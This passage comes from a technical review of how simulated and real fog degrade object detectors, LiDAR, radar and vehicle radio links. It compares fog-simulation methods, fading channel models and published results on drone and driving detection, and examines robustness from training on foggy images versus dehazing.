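A β of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02 per metre therefore means a visibility of about 600, 300 or 150 m. Fog by definition has a visibility below 1 km, so *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* sets the minimum β for fog at about 0.003. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) simulates denser fog, with β of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06, or a visibility of roughly 165, 100 and 50 m. Some formulas use a contrast threshold of 2% instead of 5%, which makes visibility 3.9/β, so a β of 0.02 means 196 m instead of 150 m. Visibility figures are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

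The table gives the share of contrast that remains at four distances.

| Distance | Visibility 600 m | Visibility 300 m | Visibility 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 50 m | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 100 m | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 150 m | 47% | 22% | 5% |

The share of contrast that survives the fog depends only on the product of β and distance. A pedestrian 50 m away in the densest of these fogs keeps the same share as one 100 m away in fog half as dense. The nearer pedestrian is still easier to detect because they cover about four times as many pixels. A test can isolate the loss of contrast by thickening the fog around a fixed scene rather than moving the target away, which also makes it smaller in the image.

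Anyone who knows t and A can solve the model's equation for J and recover the clear image, so fog that followed the model exactly would destroy no information. Information is lost because cameras add noise and round brightness to whole numbers. At 5% transmission, the coat and the wall differ by only 5 brightness levels. Restoring their original difference means multiplying by 20, which also multiplies the noise by 20. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *SynFog*, stretched the contrast of real foggy photographs and found more noise where the fog was thicker. The scattering model doesn't include this noise, so synthetic fog without added noise is probably too easy to remove.

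### Why detection can fail suddenly

Contrast falls smoothly as fog thickens, but a detector that keeps only boxes above a confidence threshold either finds an object or misses it. Suppose it needs at least 20% of the clear-air contrast to find a pedestrian 80 m away. Raising β from 0.019 to 0.021 lowers the contrast from 22% to 19%, and the detector misses the pedestrian.

Recall declines gradually if a test set contains people at many distances, because they cross the threshold at different fog densities. If the targets are all similar, they cross it together and recall drops abruptly. In one drone video from Pouladi and colleagues, the tracking accuracy (MOTA) of a detector trained on clear images fell from 0.988 at a β of 1.6 to 0.000 at 3.6. The same network trained only on foggy images still scored 0.771 at 3.6. The scattering model gives the same contrast in both cases, but training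 changes how much contrast the detector needs.

### Where the model stops applying

The formula assumes the fog is equally dense everywhere and that one value of A describes all the light in it. Xie and colleagues point out that it ignores light the scene reflects into the fog and can't properly represent street lamps or headlights. It is therefore least reliable at night.

In patchy fog, the sum of β along the line of sight replaces βd, and this sum can differ between two pixels of the same car. *Fog-FWL (2026)* describes recordings in which a fog machine filled only the space in front of the target vehicles. The fog weakened each laser ray by a different amount, and parts of the vehicles disappeared. A single β would describe such a scene badly, so the dataset grades difficulty by the ratio of the object's reflection strength in fog to its reflection strength in clear air. A ratio of at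 least 0.70 counts as easy and one below 0.40 as hard.

### LiDAR and radar

A LiDAR measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. Because the light crosses the fog twice, *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the clear-air return by exp(−2αR), where R is the distance and α corresponds to β. At 50 m in fog with 150 m visibility, a camera keeps 37% of the contrast, while a LiDAR receives 14% of its clear-air return.

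The droplets also reflect some of the pulse. If their reflection is stronger than the object's, a sensor that reports the strongest return records a point in mid-air, closer than the object. Hahner and colleagues calculate an example with a solid object 30 m away. The distance reading is correct until the fog's reflection becomes the stronger one, and then it is suddenly wrong by many metres. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection (2026)* uses the same model, in which distant objects can vanish because their returns are too weak to register.

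False points are most common where no solid object is close enough to give a strong reflection. In one real scene from Hahner and colleagues, few appeared on the left of the road, where there was a hill, and many appeared in the open space on the right. A LiDAR in fog can therefore miss real objects and also detect obstacles on an empty road, while a camera mostly just misses objects.

Fog barely affects car radar, because radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm and fog droplets are only 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments (2025)*, a survey, also calls the effect negligible. Panwar and colleagues therefore left the radar data unchanged in their simulated fog. The physics supports this choice, but their finding that radar helps at every fog density depends partly on the assumption that fog does not affect radar.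 Vehicle radios near 5.9 GHz have an even longer wavelength, so fog thick enough to block a camera's view should barely weaken the radio link.

### How a fading channel behaves

Radio engineers describe a link with an equation of the form

received signal = h × sent signal + noise

where h is the gain of the channel. Gan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *SComCP*, use it to simulate one car sending LiDAR features to another. The standard channel models differ in how h behaves.

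With additive white Gaussian noise (AWGN), h is constant and only the noise varies, so the SNR stays at its average unless the transmitted power or distance changes.

In Rayleigh fading, the signal arrives by many reflected paths, none of them dominant, as can happen when a building stands between the roadside pole and the car. The copies add up with random timing, so h varies randomly and sometimes comes close to zero. In Rician fading, one path is much stronger than the others, usually the direct line of sight. The factor K is the power in that path divided by the total power in the others. Rician fading with a K of zero is Rayleigh fading, and as K grows, the channel approaches a constant gain.

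The probability of an outage, meaning an SNR below the receiver's decoding threshold, is easy to derive for Rayleigh fading. The many paths add up to a gain with two independent parts, each following a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same spread. The received power is proportional to the sum of their squares, which follows an exponential distribution. The chance that the SNR exceeds a given threshold is therefore exp(−threshold/mean SNR), and

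outage probability = 1 − exp(−threshold/mean SNR)

Both SNRs in the formula are plain ratios, so one must convert them from decibels first.

| Mean SNR relative to the threshold | Outage with AWGN | Outage with Rayleigh fading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dB below | 100% | 86% |
| equal | 0% | 63% |
| 10 dB above | 0% | 9.5% |
| 20 dB above | 0% | 1.0% |
| 30 dB above | 0% | 0.1% |

*Lecture 3 (2021)*, from a Lund University course on wireless channels, works through the 63% and 1% cases and calls the extra power the "fading margin". Each tenfold cut in outage takes about ten times the power, so a Rayleigh link that fails once in a thousand messages needs about a thousand times the power that would just suffice without fading.

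A direct path greatly reduces the chance of an outage. With the mean SNR 10 dB above the threshold, the outage probability is 9.5% for Rayleigh fading, while the corresponding Rician formula gives about 4.6% for a K of 2 and 0.2% for a K of 8. Mounting a radio on a tall pole can therefore raise the average signal and also make it steadier.

On an idealised AWGN channel, the share of messages delivered jumps from zero to one when the SNR reaches the threshold. On a Rayleigh channel, the share rises gradually with the mean SNR, although each message still either arrives or fails. When the mean SNR is below the threshold, fading helps, because the signal is sometimes strong enough for a few messages to get through.

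### From lost messages to lower scores

A car that misses a message still has its own sensors. If p is the outage probability, its expected score is a mixture:

expected score = (1 − p) × score with the message + p × score without it

Suppose a car finds 90% of pedestrians with the roadside message and 50% without it. On a Rayleigh channel with the mean SNR equal to the threshold, expected recall is 65%. It rises to 86% with a 10 dB margin and just under 90% with 20 dB. Recall doesn't fall below the 50% floor, however bad the link becomes. Results from a test of the radio link therefore also have to include the car's recall without the message, because two systems with identical links can have very different floors.

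The floor depends on the situation. In Yang and colleagues' road test, the car hit the hidden dummy when it received no message, so the floor there was zero. Averaging over many ordinary scenes would raise the floor and understate the link's importance at the crosswalk.

The formula is exact for scores that average over separate objects or trials, such as recall or the success rate, but only approximate for average precision, which ranks boxes from all the images together. The scores must also come from the scenes in which messages go missing. If a truck blocks both the car's view and the radio path, messages fail when the car most needs them, so its average score without messages across all scenes would overstate its performance in those scenes.

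Losses can also cluster in time. A car waiting at a junction can sit in a spot with weak signal for several messages, so if the outage probability is 9.5%, its chance of losing three messages in a row could also be close to 9.5%.

### The cliff effect

Conventional digital links compress the data, then add check bits that let the receiver correct errors. The most data such a link can carry reliably is the channel capacity, log₂(1 + SNR) bits per transmitted symbol. A good code corrects nearly all errors when its data rate is below capacity and fails when the rate is above it. If capacity is only slightly above the data rate, a small fall in SNR can therefore take the link from almost perfect to useless, which engineers call the cliff effect.

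The formula shows roughly where the cliff lies. A common scheme called 16-QAM sends 4 bits per symbol. If half are check bits, 2 bits of data remain, and capacity reaches 2 bits at an SNR of 3, or 4.8 dB. With the same code, the denser 256-QAM carries 4 bits of data per symbol but needs an SNR of 15, or 11.8 dB. In simulations by Gan and colleagues, both schemes showed a cliff, and detection was better with 256-QAM at high SNR and with 16-QAM at low SNR.

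Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Attribute-Relation Model Driven Adaptive Hierarchical Transmission for Multimodal Semantic Communication*, simulated sending compressed images using 16-QAM, with check bits making up half of the transmitted bits. They allowed 1.5 dB for imperfect coding, which moves the estimated cliff to about 6.3 dB. With one image format, decoding failed every time at 4 dB, 66% of the time at 6 dB, 8% at 8 dB and under 1% at 10 dB. Compression worsens the loss because the decoder needs earlier data to interpret later data, so one missing block can make the rest of the image unreadable. Li and colleagues calculated these failure rates from the capacity formula without running a real decoder, so the rates illustrate the theory but don't test it independently.

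Their fading results also fit the prediction that fading helps below the threshold. At a mean SNR of 0 dB, well below the threshold, both digital schemes recovered about 11% of objects on a Rayleigh channel and 9% on a steadier Rician channel with a K of 8. Above the threshold, theory predicts better recovery on the Rician channel.

### Joint source-channel coding

Joint source-channel coding replaces separate compression and error protection with one learned code. One neural network turns the image or its features directly into signal values, and a second turns the noisy received values back into features. Gan and colleagues trained both networks with a simulated Rayleigh channel between them, at SNRs from 0 to 20 dB. A little noise shifts the received values slightly, so the features are slightly wrong rather than lost, and detection declines gradually. Small feature errors can still move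 a box, so the loss should be larger under a strict IoU threshold. Gan and colleagues found a larger gap to an error-free link at an IoU threshold of 0.7 than at 0.5.

A gradual decline can still be large. Li and colleagues scored each recovered scene description by the number of corrections it needed, relative to its size. This error rose from 0.70 at 10 dB to 1.31 at 4 dB for an earlier joint-coding method. The digital schemes had failed completely at 4 dB, where they scored 1.41.

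Joint coding also weakens the argument for a floor. A digital receiver can tell from the check bits that a message is damaged, discard it and fall back on the car's own sensors. A joint decoder always produces features, and the car may merge bad ones with its own good ones. In one of Gan and colleagues' tests at 0 dB on a Rayleigh channel, giving an older system a better method of choosing which features to send lowered its detection score by 4.9%. They attribute this to noise damaging the chosen features and the errors spreading when the car merged them. The test compared the new method with the system's original one, so it does not show that the car did worse than it would have done alone. But joint coding does not rule that out, so a careful design needs some way to ignore messages that are too noisy.

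### Why occlusion has no comparable law

One can write occlusion in the same form as fog:

I = J·m + O(1 − m)

where O is the brightness of the object in front, and m is 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one. In uniform fog, β and the distance determine t for every pixel. No such rule determines m, which depends on the shape and position of whatever happens to be in the way. If one divides a pedestrian's outline into ten equal cells, there are 252 ways to hide five of them. All have an occlusion level of 50%, and a detector may respond to each differently.

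Which part of a person is hidden can matter more than how much. If a detector relies mainly on the outline of the head and shoulders, a low wall that hides the legs may do little harm, while a sign that hides a smaller area at head height causes a miss. How the hidden area is distributed also matters. Railings can cover half of a person in thin strips and leave some of every body part visible, whereas a parked van hides one half completely.

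What blocks a pedestrian from view also affects detection. If it is another pedestrian, the detector receives evidence of a person but must determine how many there are. To avoid counting someone twice, many detectors delete any box that overlaps heavily with a more confident one, which can remove the box for the person behind.

Geometry can predict the drop in one limited case, where a straight edge hides one side of a person. A tight box around the visible part then has an IoU equal to the visible share, so it fails a threshold of 0.75 once more than a quarter of the person is hidden. This reflects the scoring method more than the detector's ability to see the person. Detectors trained on full-body labels learn to guess where the hidden part ends and can do better.

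A curve of performance against the share of an object that is hidden is therefore an average over the particular occlusions in a test set. It can't be transferred to another place by converting β and distance, as a fog curve can in principle.

### Combining losses

Two banks of fog that transmit 70% and 80% of the light transmit 56% together. The simplest expectation for detection scores copies this rule and multiplies the retentions:

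combined retention = retention under the first condition × retention under the second

Multiplying the fractions that survive each loss should work best when the losses happen in separate stages and have unrelated causes. Suppose only a pole-mounted camera can see a pedestrian, and it sends its detections to a car by radio. In fog, the camera makes 70% of the detections it would make in clear air, and the radio link delivers 80% of messages. The car then receives 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the detections it would get in clear air over a perfect link. Independence is a reasonable assumption here because fog barely affects the radio.

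Multiplying the fractions still detected under each condition is less reasonable when the same objects are vulnerable to both. Suppose a detector finds 100 pedestrians in clear, open scenes, and would miss 30 of them with fog alone and 20 with occlusion alone. If the 20 are all among the 30, for example because they are far away, the detector still finds 70 when both conditions are present. If the two groups don't overlap, it finds 50. Multiplying gives 56, which lies between these limits. A result below 50 means the detector missed some people it would have found under either condition alone.

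Such losses are likely near a confidence threshold. Suppose a detector with a clear view is 90% confident about a pedestrian, and the detection threshold is 50%. Fog alone lowers its confidence to 65% and occlusion alone lowers it to 60%, so it detects the person in both cases. If the proportional reductions multiply, fog and occlusion together lower it to 43%, and the detector misses the person. Retention for this person is 1 under each condition alone, so the rule gives 1 for the combination, but the actual value is 0. A system can therefore pass separate tests for fog and occlusion and still fail when they occur together.

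The rule also fails when one source of information makes up for another. Suppose the car finds 90% of pedestrians with the roadside message and 50% without it, and fog lowers these figures to 80% and 20%. If the link loses half the messages, expected recall is 70% in clear air and 50% in fog. Retention is 0.89 for fog alone and 0.78 for message loss alone, which multiply to 0.69. The actual combined retention is 0.56, because the car depends more on the messages in fog.

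Combining different types of sensor can have the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues note that bad conditions often impair only one type, as when sun glare affects a camera but not a radar. If fog makes the camera miss 40% of cars and the radar independently misses 20%, a system that accepts a detection from either misses only 8%, because the miss rates multiply instead of the retentions.

The multiplicative figure works best as a reference point for an experiment that applies both conditions at once. Determining whether a lower result is a real interaction also requires results for each condition alone on the same scenes, and the clean baseline.

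## Controlled experiments with simulated fog

Most measurements of how fog affects a detector come from adding simulated fog to clear images while keeping the scenes and labels the same. But simulation methods differ, and the choice of method affects both the size of the measured performance loss and the meaning of the severity scale.

### Three ways to draw fog

ImageNet-C simulates fog with a random cloud texture that does not depend on distance, so a thick patch may cover a car 10 m away and miss one 100 m away. Its five severity levels have no physical unit. The method suits photographs without distance data, such as those in COCO-C. It can measure how sensitive a detector is to a patchy grey overlay, but not the distance at which the detector starts to miss cars.

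For depth-based fog, the scattering model uses each pixel's distance, so distant objects fade more than near ones. Foggy Cityscapes has distances in metres, and its three fog densities correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m. In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a 2015 detector, on these images after their standard, stylized and combined training. None of the training images contained fog. The table gives AP, with retention in brackets.

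| Training | Clear | 600 m | 300 m | 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.4 | 30.2 (83%) | 25.1 (69%) | 18.7 (51%) |
| Stylized | 28.5 | 26.2 (92%) | 24.7 (87%) | 22.5 (79%) |
| Combined | 36.3 | 32.2 (89%) | 29.9 (82%) | 26.2 (72%) |

With standard training, AP fell by 5.1 points when visibility was first halved and by another 6.4 when it was halved again. Stylized training had the highest retention throughout, but its AP exceeded that of standard training only in the thickest fog. Combined training had the highest AP at all three fog densities and barely reduced AP in clear air. A detector can therefore become more robust to fog without any fog in its training data.

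The third method guesses the distance from a pixel's position in the image. Agarwal, Birman and Hadar (2024), in *WARLearn*, use the formula

d = √(longer side of the image) − 0.04 × (distance from the image centre)

with both lengths in pixels. The fog is thickest in the middle of the picture and thins towards the corners. Levy Birkental and colleagues adopted this formula for their drone videos and checked it against the apparent size of 280,067 labelled drones. If the formula captured real distance, drones near the centre should look smaller. Position explained less than 1% of the variation in size.

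### A drone detector at ten fog levels

Levy Birkental and colleagues used colour videos from a camera on a ground-based turret that follows drones. They trained two versions of YOLOv5m, a medium-sized detector with about 21 million parameters, one on clear images only and the other on equal numbers of clear and foggy images. The foggy images were divided evenly among ten fog levels, from β = 0.05 to 0.14. They trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 91 videos from separate recordings.

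The table gives the mean and standard deviation of mAP@50:95 over the three runs. The second column comes from the depth formula, assuming the program adds fog to full-size frames, 1,920 pixels wide.

| β | Contrast left at image centre | Clear-trained mAP | Clear-trained recall | Fog-trained mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.567 ± 0.002 | 0.919 | 0.515 ± 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 0.373 ± 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.496 ± 0.001 |
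| 0.06 | 7% | 0.278 ± 0.020 | 0.580 | 0.482 ± 0.002 |
| 0.07 | 5% | 0.188 ± 0.017 | 0.382 | 0.463 ± 0.004 |
| 0.08 | 3% | 0.122 ± 0.008 | 0.362 | 0.437 ± 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 1.3% | 0.066 ± 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.365 ± 0.003 |
| 0.12 | 0.5% | 0.038 ± 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.243 ± 0.002 |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.022 ± 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.093 ± 0.002 |

The detector trained on clear images lost 96% of its mAP between clear air and the thickest fog. About a third of that loss had occurred by the lightest fog level, 70% by the third and over 90% by the sixth (β = 0.10). A test with only one clear and one foggy condition would not have shown that most of the loss came at the lighter levels. If the foggy condition had been β = 0.14, linear interpolation between the two scores would have given an mAP of 0.29 at β = 0.07, but the measured value was 0.188.

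Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that mAP drops most steeply at the onset of fog, but the spacing of the fog levels makes this doubtful. The first step, from β = 0 to 0.05, is five times as wide as the others. Per 0.01 of β, mAP fell by an average of 0.039 in the first step and by 0.095 in the next. The curve could be fairly flat in thin fog and then steepen, as one would expect if the detector needs a minimum contrast, but the experiment included no levels between 0 and 0.05. Even the lightest fog level removes 89% of the contrast at the image centre.

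Results also varied more between training runs than the paper's text suggests. The text gives a maximum standard deviation of 0.006 for the clear-trained detector, but the paper's table lists 0.020 at β = 0.06, twelve times the clear-air value. The variation is largest where the curve is steepest, probably because many drones there are barely detectable, so small differences between runs affect whether the detector finds them. Results at neighbouring fog levels in that range differ by about 0.09, so the variation is too small to cast doubt on the curve's overall shape.

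A control experiment replaced the radial fog with uniform fog, using the average depth of the radial pattern everywhere. The mAP of the clear-trained detector fell from 0.492 at β = 0.05 to 0.114 at β = 0.14. The radial pattern is therefore not the only cause of the steep decline, but it does determine where on the β axis the decline occurs. Most drones are near the centre, because the operator keeps the turret pointed at them, and the depth there is more than twice the average. At the lightest level, uniform fog leaves about 36% of the contrast, and the detector kept 87% of its clean score. Only a sixth of the total loss had occurred by then, which also suggests that the curve is steepest later. The control used a single training run.

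Both detectors also scored lower in brighter fog at the same β, but the fog-trained one scored higher than the other at every brightness setting tested.

Training on fog lowered the clean score by 9% and raised every foggy score, with the largest gain, 0.320, at β = 0.09. The clear-trained detector fell to half of its clean mAP at a β of about 0.06, and the fog-trained detector fell to the same mAP at about 0.11. The fog-trained detector's score still collapsed at higher β. With 0.2% of the contrast left, a black drone against a white sky at the centre of the frame differs from its background by about half a brightness level out of 255, which rounding can erase. No training can recover a drone erased this way, so the remaining detections probably come from nearer the edges, where the fog is thinner.

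The fog-trained detector was also tested on the same fog pattern it was trained on, so part of its gain may come from learning that the fog is always thickest in the middle. The uniform-fog control would have tested this, but it was run only on the clear-trained detector.

### Small drones

Levy Birkental and colleagues predicted that fog would harm detection of small drones most, but found no support for this when they compared relative losses in the thickest fog. The detector trained on clear images lost 96.0% of its mAP for drones under 50 pixels, 98.3% for those of 50 to 90 pixels and 97.5% for larger ones.

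By then, however, all three scores were at or below 0.021, too low for a useful comparison. At the lightest fog level, the same detector lost 52% for small drones, 36% for medium ones and 24% for large ones, which is the predicted order. The fog-trained detector showed that order even in the thickest fog, with losses of 87%, 85% and 77%.

The radial fog probably understates the effect, because large drones cluster more tightly at the centre, where the fog is thickest. In real fog, a drone that looks small is often far away, so it also loses more contrast. The prediction therefore remains unsettled rather than refuted. The test set contains only two drones under 10 pixels, so it provides no evidence about the very smallest ones.

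Levy Birkental and colleagues also tested the detector trained on clear images with larger inputs, in case shrinking the frames had caused it to miss small drones. The detector did worse in every condition, including clear air, where recall for small drones fell from 0.947 to 0.917. It had trained only on the smaller images, so this result cannot be used to separate the effect of fog from that of resolution.

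### Why β values cannot be compared across studies

β is always multiplied by distance, so the same value describes very different fogs if one study measures distance in metres and another on a scale from 0 to 1. Pouladi and colleagues estimate depth with MiDaS, a network that ranks the pixels of a single photograph from near to far, and rescale the result so that the farthest point has a depth of 1. The table therefore converts each study's β range into the share of contrast that remains at a reference point.

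| Images | Depth scale | β | Reference point | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes | metres | 0.005 to 0.02 | 50 m away | 78% to 37% |
| Pouladi and colleagues | 0 to 1 | 0.4 to 3.6 | farthest point | 67% to 3% |
| WARLearn | from image size (about 500 pixels) | 0.05 to 0.14 | image centre | 33% to 4% |
| Levy Birkental and colleagues | from image size (1,920 pixels) | 0.05 to 0.14 | image centre | 11% to 0.2% |

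β alone does not show which study has the thickest fog. Pouladi and colleagues use by far the highest β, but Levy Birkental and colleagues' thickest fog, with a β 26 times smaller, leaves less than a tenth as much contrast at the reference point.

Over the same β range, the WARLearn detector's mAP@50 stayed between 0.742 and 0.761, while that of the clear-trained drone detector fell from 0.819 to 0.048. The last two rows explain most of this apparent contradiction. Levy Birkental and colleagues suggest that the tasks also differ. WARLearn detects 20 kinds of everyday object in busy scenes, while a drone against an even sky has little contrast to begin with.

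Image size matters at least as much. The depth formula contains the square root of the image's longer side, so a frame 1,920 pixels wide is assigned about twice as much depth at its centre as a typical photograph from Pascal VOC, the dataset used in WARLearn. WARLearn's thickest fog, at β = 0.14, leaves about as much contrast at the centre as the drone study's third level, at β = 0.07. The flat WARLearn curve therefore covers only the start of the range in which the drone detector collapsed.

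The two curves also come from detectors with different training. Agarwal and colleagues adapted theirs to the same fog densities they tested. They started from a YOLOv3 trained on clear photographs, whose mAP@50 fell from 76.3 on clear images to an average of 53.6 over the ten fog levels, retaining 70% of its clear-image score.

The fairest comparison is with the fog-trained drone detector at β = 0.07, where both training and fog thickness roughly match. Its mAP@50 was 0.882, or 94% of its clean score. The remaining discrepancy is small, and the difference between the tasks could explain it.

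Even WARLearn lost precision as the fog thickened. Its recall stayed near 0.80, but its precision fell from 0.658 in the lightest fog to 0.566 in the thickest, so false boxes rose from 52 to 77 for every 100 correct ones.

Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by reporting the contrast that remains at each labelled object. This measure has no unit of distance, but fog brightness, camera noise and object size would still affect the result.

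### Training on fog or removing it

Pouladi and colleagues compared two ways to help a detector that fails in fog: retraining it on foggy images or running each image through a dehazing network first. They trained three sizes of the YOLO11 detector on drone images, replacing 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the clear images with foggy copies. They tested each detector on clear images, images with five densities of fog, and dehazed versions of the foggy images.

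DehazeFormer, a transformer network, was chosen for the dehazing because its output matched the clear originals most closely among four methods. In the lightest fog, it reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 39.3 dB, against 12.6 dB for a classical method that relies on the darkest pixels in each patch. In the thickest fog, DehazeFormer's score fell to 23.9 dB. The test favoured DehazeFormer because it had been trained on the same kind of synthetic fog that it had to remove.

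Dehazing consistently helped detectors trained only on clear images, but never brought them back to their score on clean images. Training on foggy images helped more. Most of that gain came from including any fog, and the exact proportion of foggy images mattered less. Once a detector had trained on fog, dehazing added little and sometimes made detection worse.

Pouladi and colleagues show their detection results only as graphs but give full numerical results for tracking. They combined the detectors with ByteTrack, a program that links detection boxes from frame to frame, and ran them on four drone videos. The table gives the MOTA scores averaged over the four videos and three detector sizes.

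| Training images | Clear video | β = 1.6, foggy | β = 1.6, dehazed | β = 3.6, foggy | β = 3.6, dehazed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Half foggy | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| All foggy | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In the thickest fog, dehazing more than tripled the score of the clear-trained detectors, but they still scored lower than the fog-trained detectors without dehazing. In the moderate fog, dehazing restored the clear-trained detectors to their clear-video score. Fog training also improved tracking in clear video, whereas Levy Birkental and colleagues found that it lowered the clean score. The tracking videos came from a different dataset than the training images, so the foggy copies may have helped simply by making the training data more varied. Small differences in the table are not reliable evidence, because there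 were only four videos and one was very hard for every detector.

Results on some videos were much worse than the averages. In one video at β = 3.6, the largest detector trained on clear images found nothing in the fog and had a MOTA of zero. Dehazing lowered this to −0.578, so the detector must have produced many false alarms on the dehazed images. A drone covers few pixels, and Pouladi and colleagues suspect that small halos and distorted edges from dehazing are enough to cause detection errors.

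The tracker can increase the loss. For one fog-trained detector in another video, dehazing lowered the score from 0.940 to 0.760 with ByteTrack and from 0.860 to 0.300 with BoT-SORT. Both trackers start from the same detector's output, so much of the loss with BoT-SORT must arise when it links the boxes. Over the whole experiment, though, the choice of detector mattered much more than the choice of tracker.

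*WARLearn* reaches the same ranking with everyday photographs. The method copies the backbone of a detector trained on clear images, then trains the copy until its features for a foggy image match the original's features for the clear version. The part that turns features into boxes stays unchanged. The next table compares this method with a dehazing network, C2PNet, and with ordinary training on a mixture of clear and foggy images. Scores are mAP@50, and the fog column averages the ten fog levels.

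| Method | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 trained on clear images | 76.3 | 53.6 |
| The same, after dehazing | not given | 66.5 |
| YOLOv3 trained on the mixture | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| WARLearn | 69.1 | 75.1 |
| WARLearn, after dehazing | not given | 69.3 |

Dehazing recovered more than half of the loss for the detector trained on clear images but lowered the adapted detector's score by almost 6 points. It also added 77 milliseconds per image on the test computer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre. WARLearn adds no delay because the adapted network is the same size as the original.

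The two detectors trained on fog score higher in fog than in clear air. WARLearn's retention in fog is therefore 109% against its own clear-air score, but 98% against the original detector's clean score of 76.3. The training mixture contained ten foggy copies of every clear photograph, which made clear images unusual and lowered the two detectors' clear-air scores by 7 to 10 points.

Feature matching may matter less for newer detectors. YOLOv8 scored 76.0 in fog after ordinary training on the mixture and 76.6 with WARLearn. Most of the benefit for YOLOv8 came from training on foggy images.

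### Whether surviving boxes stay accurate

Fog can cause a detector to miss an object or to draw its box inaccurately. Levy Birkental and colleagues report little loss of box accuracy. Among correct detections, the mean IoU stayed near 0.75 at every fog level for both versions of the detector. By contrast, Pouladi and colleagues infer that boxes became less accurate in thick fog, because mAP@50:95, which rewards tight boxes, fell more than mAP@50 in their tests.

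The steady IoU is weaker evidence than it looks because it averages only boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.25. A box that falls below either limit drops out of the average instead of lowering it. The drones still detected in thick fog are also likely to be the easy ones, which may have had tighter boxes all along. The mean could then stay constant while every box gets worse.

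Levy Birkental and colleagues' scores follow the pattern that Pouladi and colleagues describe. For the clear-trained detector, mAP@50:95 was 59% of mAP@50 in clear air, 46% at β = 0.05 and 37% at β = 0.07. At the lightest fog level, the detector lost 14% of its mAP@50 but 34% of its mAP@50:95. If fog had only removed some detections and left the remaining detections unchanged, the two scores should have fallen by similar proportions.

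Both findings can be true if high-confidence boxes stay tight in fog while low-confidence ones, which count towards mAP but not towards the IoU average, become loose. On balance, the evidence suggests that the boxes lose some accuracy, although missed drones clearly account for most of the drop in performance. A direct test would compare the IoU of boxes in clear air and in fog for the drones that the detector finds in both.

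### LiDAR and camera-LiDAR fusion

Testing a car that combines a camera with a LiDAR in simulated fog requires adding the fog to both sensors' data. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues added fog and other corruptions, at five severities each, to three driving datasets, producing KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. They used Hahner and colleagues' physical simulation for the LiDAR fog but an ordinary image effect for the camera, so the fog at a given severity level may be thicker for one sensor than for the other.

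The table shows some of their detectors on the first two, with scores in fog averaged over the five severities. The KITTI-C figures are for cars.

| Detector | Sensors | Benchmark | Clean | Fog | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | LiDAR | KITTI-C | 84.4 | 79.5 | 94% |
| 3DSSD | LiDAR | KITTI-C | 80.0 | 45.9 | 57% |
| Focals Conv | both | KITTI-C | 85.9 | 44.6 | 52% |
| PGD | camera | KITTI-C | 8.1 | 0.9 | 11% |
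| CenterPoint | LiDAR | nuScenes-C | 59.3 | 43.8 | 74% |
| BEVFusion | both | nuScenes-C | 68.5 | 54.1 | 79% |
| BEVFormer | camera | nuScenes-C | 41.7 | 32.8 | 79% |

On KITTI-C, adding a camera seems to make detection worse in fog. The fusion detector Focals Conv scored slightly higher than the LiDAR-only PV-RCNN in clear air but 35 points lower in fog. EPNet, the other fusion detector, also lost almost half of its score. Dong and colleagues explain that a fusion detector can use one good sensor to make up for a bad one, but takes in errors from both when both are degraded. When they tested this by adding noise to both of Focals Conv's inputs, its score fell below those of LiDAR-only detectors.

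On nuScenes-C, the three fusion detectors lost only about a fifth of their scores and did better in fog than every LiDAR-only or camera-only detector. Dong and colleagues point out that nuScenes includes bad weather such as rain, so its detectors had already been trained on some. The two benchmarks in the table also use different detectors and different scoring. KITTI-C requires a three-dimensional IoU of 0.7 for cars, while nuScenes-C uses only the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes, so a box of slightly the wrong size can fail on KITTI-C and pass on nuScenes-C. The results therefore show that fusion detectors can do better or worse than single-sensor detectors in fog, but they don't settle whether fusion itself helps.

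PV-RCNN's high retention on KITTI-C applies only to cars. For pedestrians, its score fell from 54.5 in clear air to 0.7 in fog, and the other three LiDAR detectors tested on pedestrians all ended below 4. A pedestrian reflects far fewer laser pulses than a car, so losing a few returns probably leaves too little to recognise. The car scores alone would make LiDAR seem nearly immune to fog.

### Infrared and open-vocabulary detectors

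Thermal infrared cameras record heat, so they work in the dark. Developers usually build detectors for them by retraining one that learned from ordinary photographs. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) tested how such detectors respond to corrupted infrared images of pedestrians. Before retraining, their Faster R-CNN had an AP of 71.2 on clean infrared images. Full retraining raised this to 93.7, but in the strongest fog the retrained detector scored only 50.9, while the original scored 59.6. The retrained detector's score in that fog also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points compared with 0.9 on clean images.

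Two gentler ways of changing the detector avoided most of the damage, so the damage came from how the detector was changed. Retraining only the final layers gave 91.8 on clean images and 87.1 in fog. Medeiros and colleagues also averaged the weights of the original and fully retrained detectors, which took no further training and gave 96.1 on clean images and 84.5 in fog. Full retraining seems to overwrite general features that still work when contrast is low.

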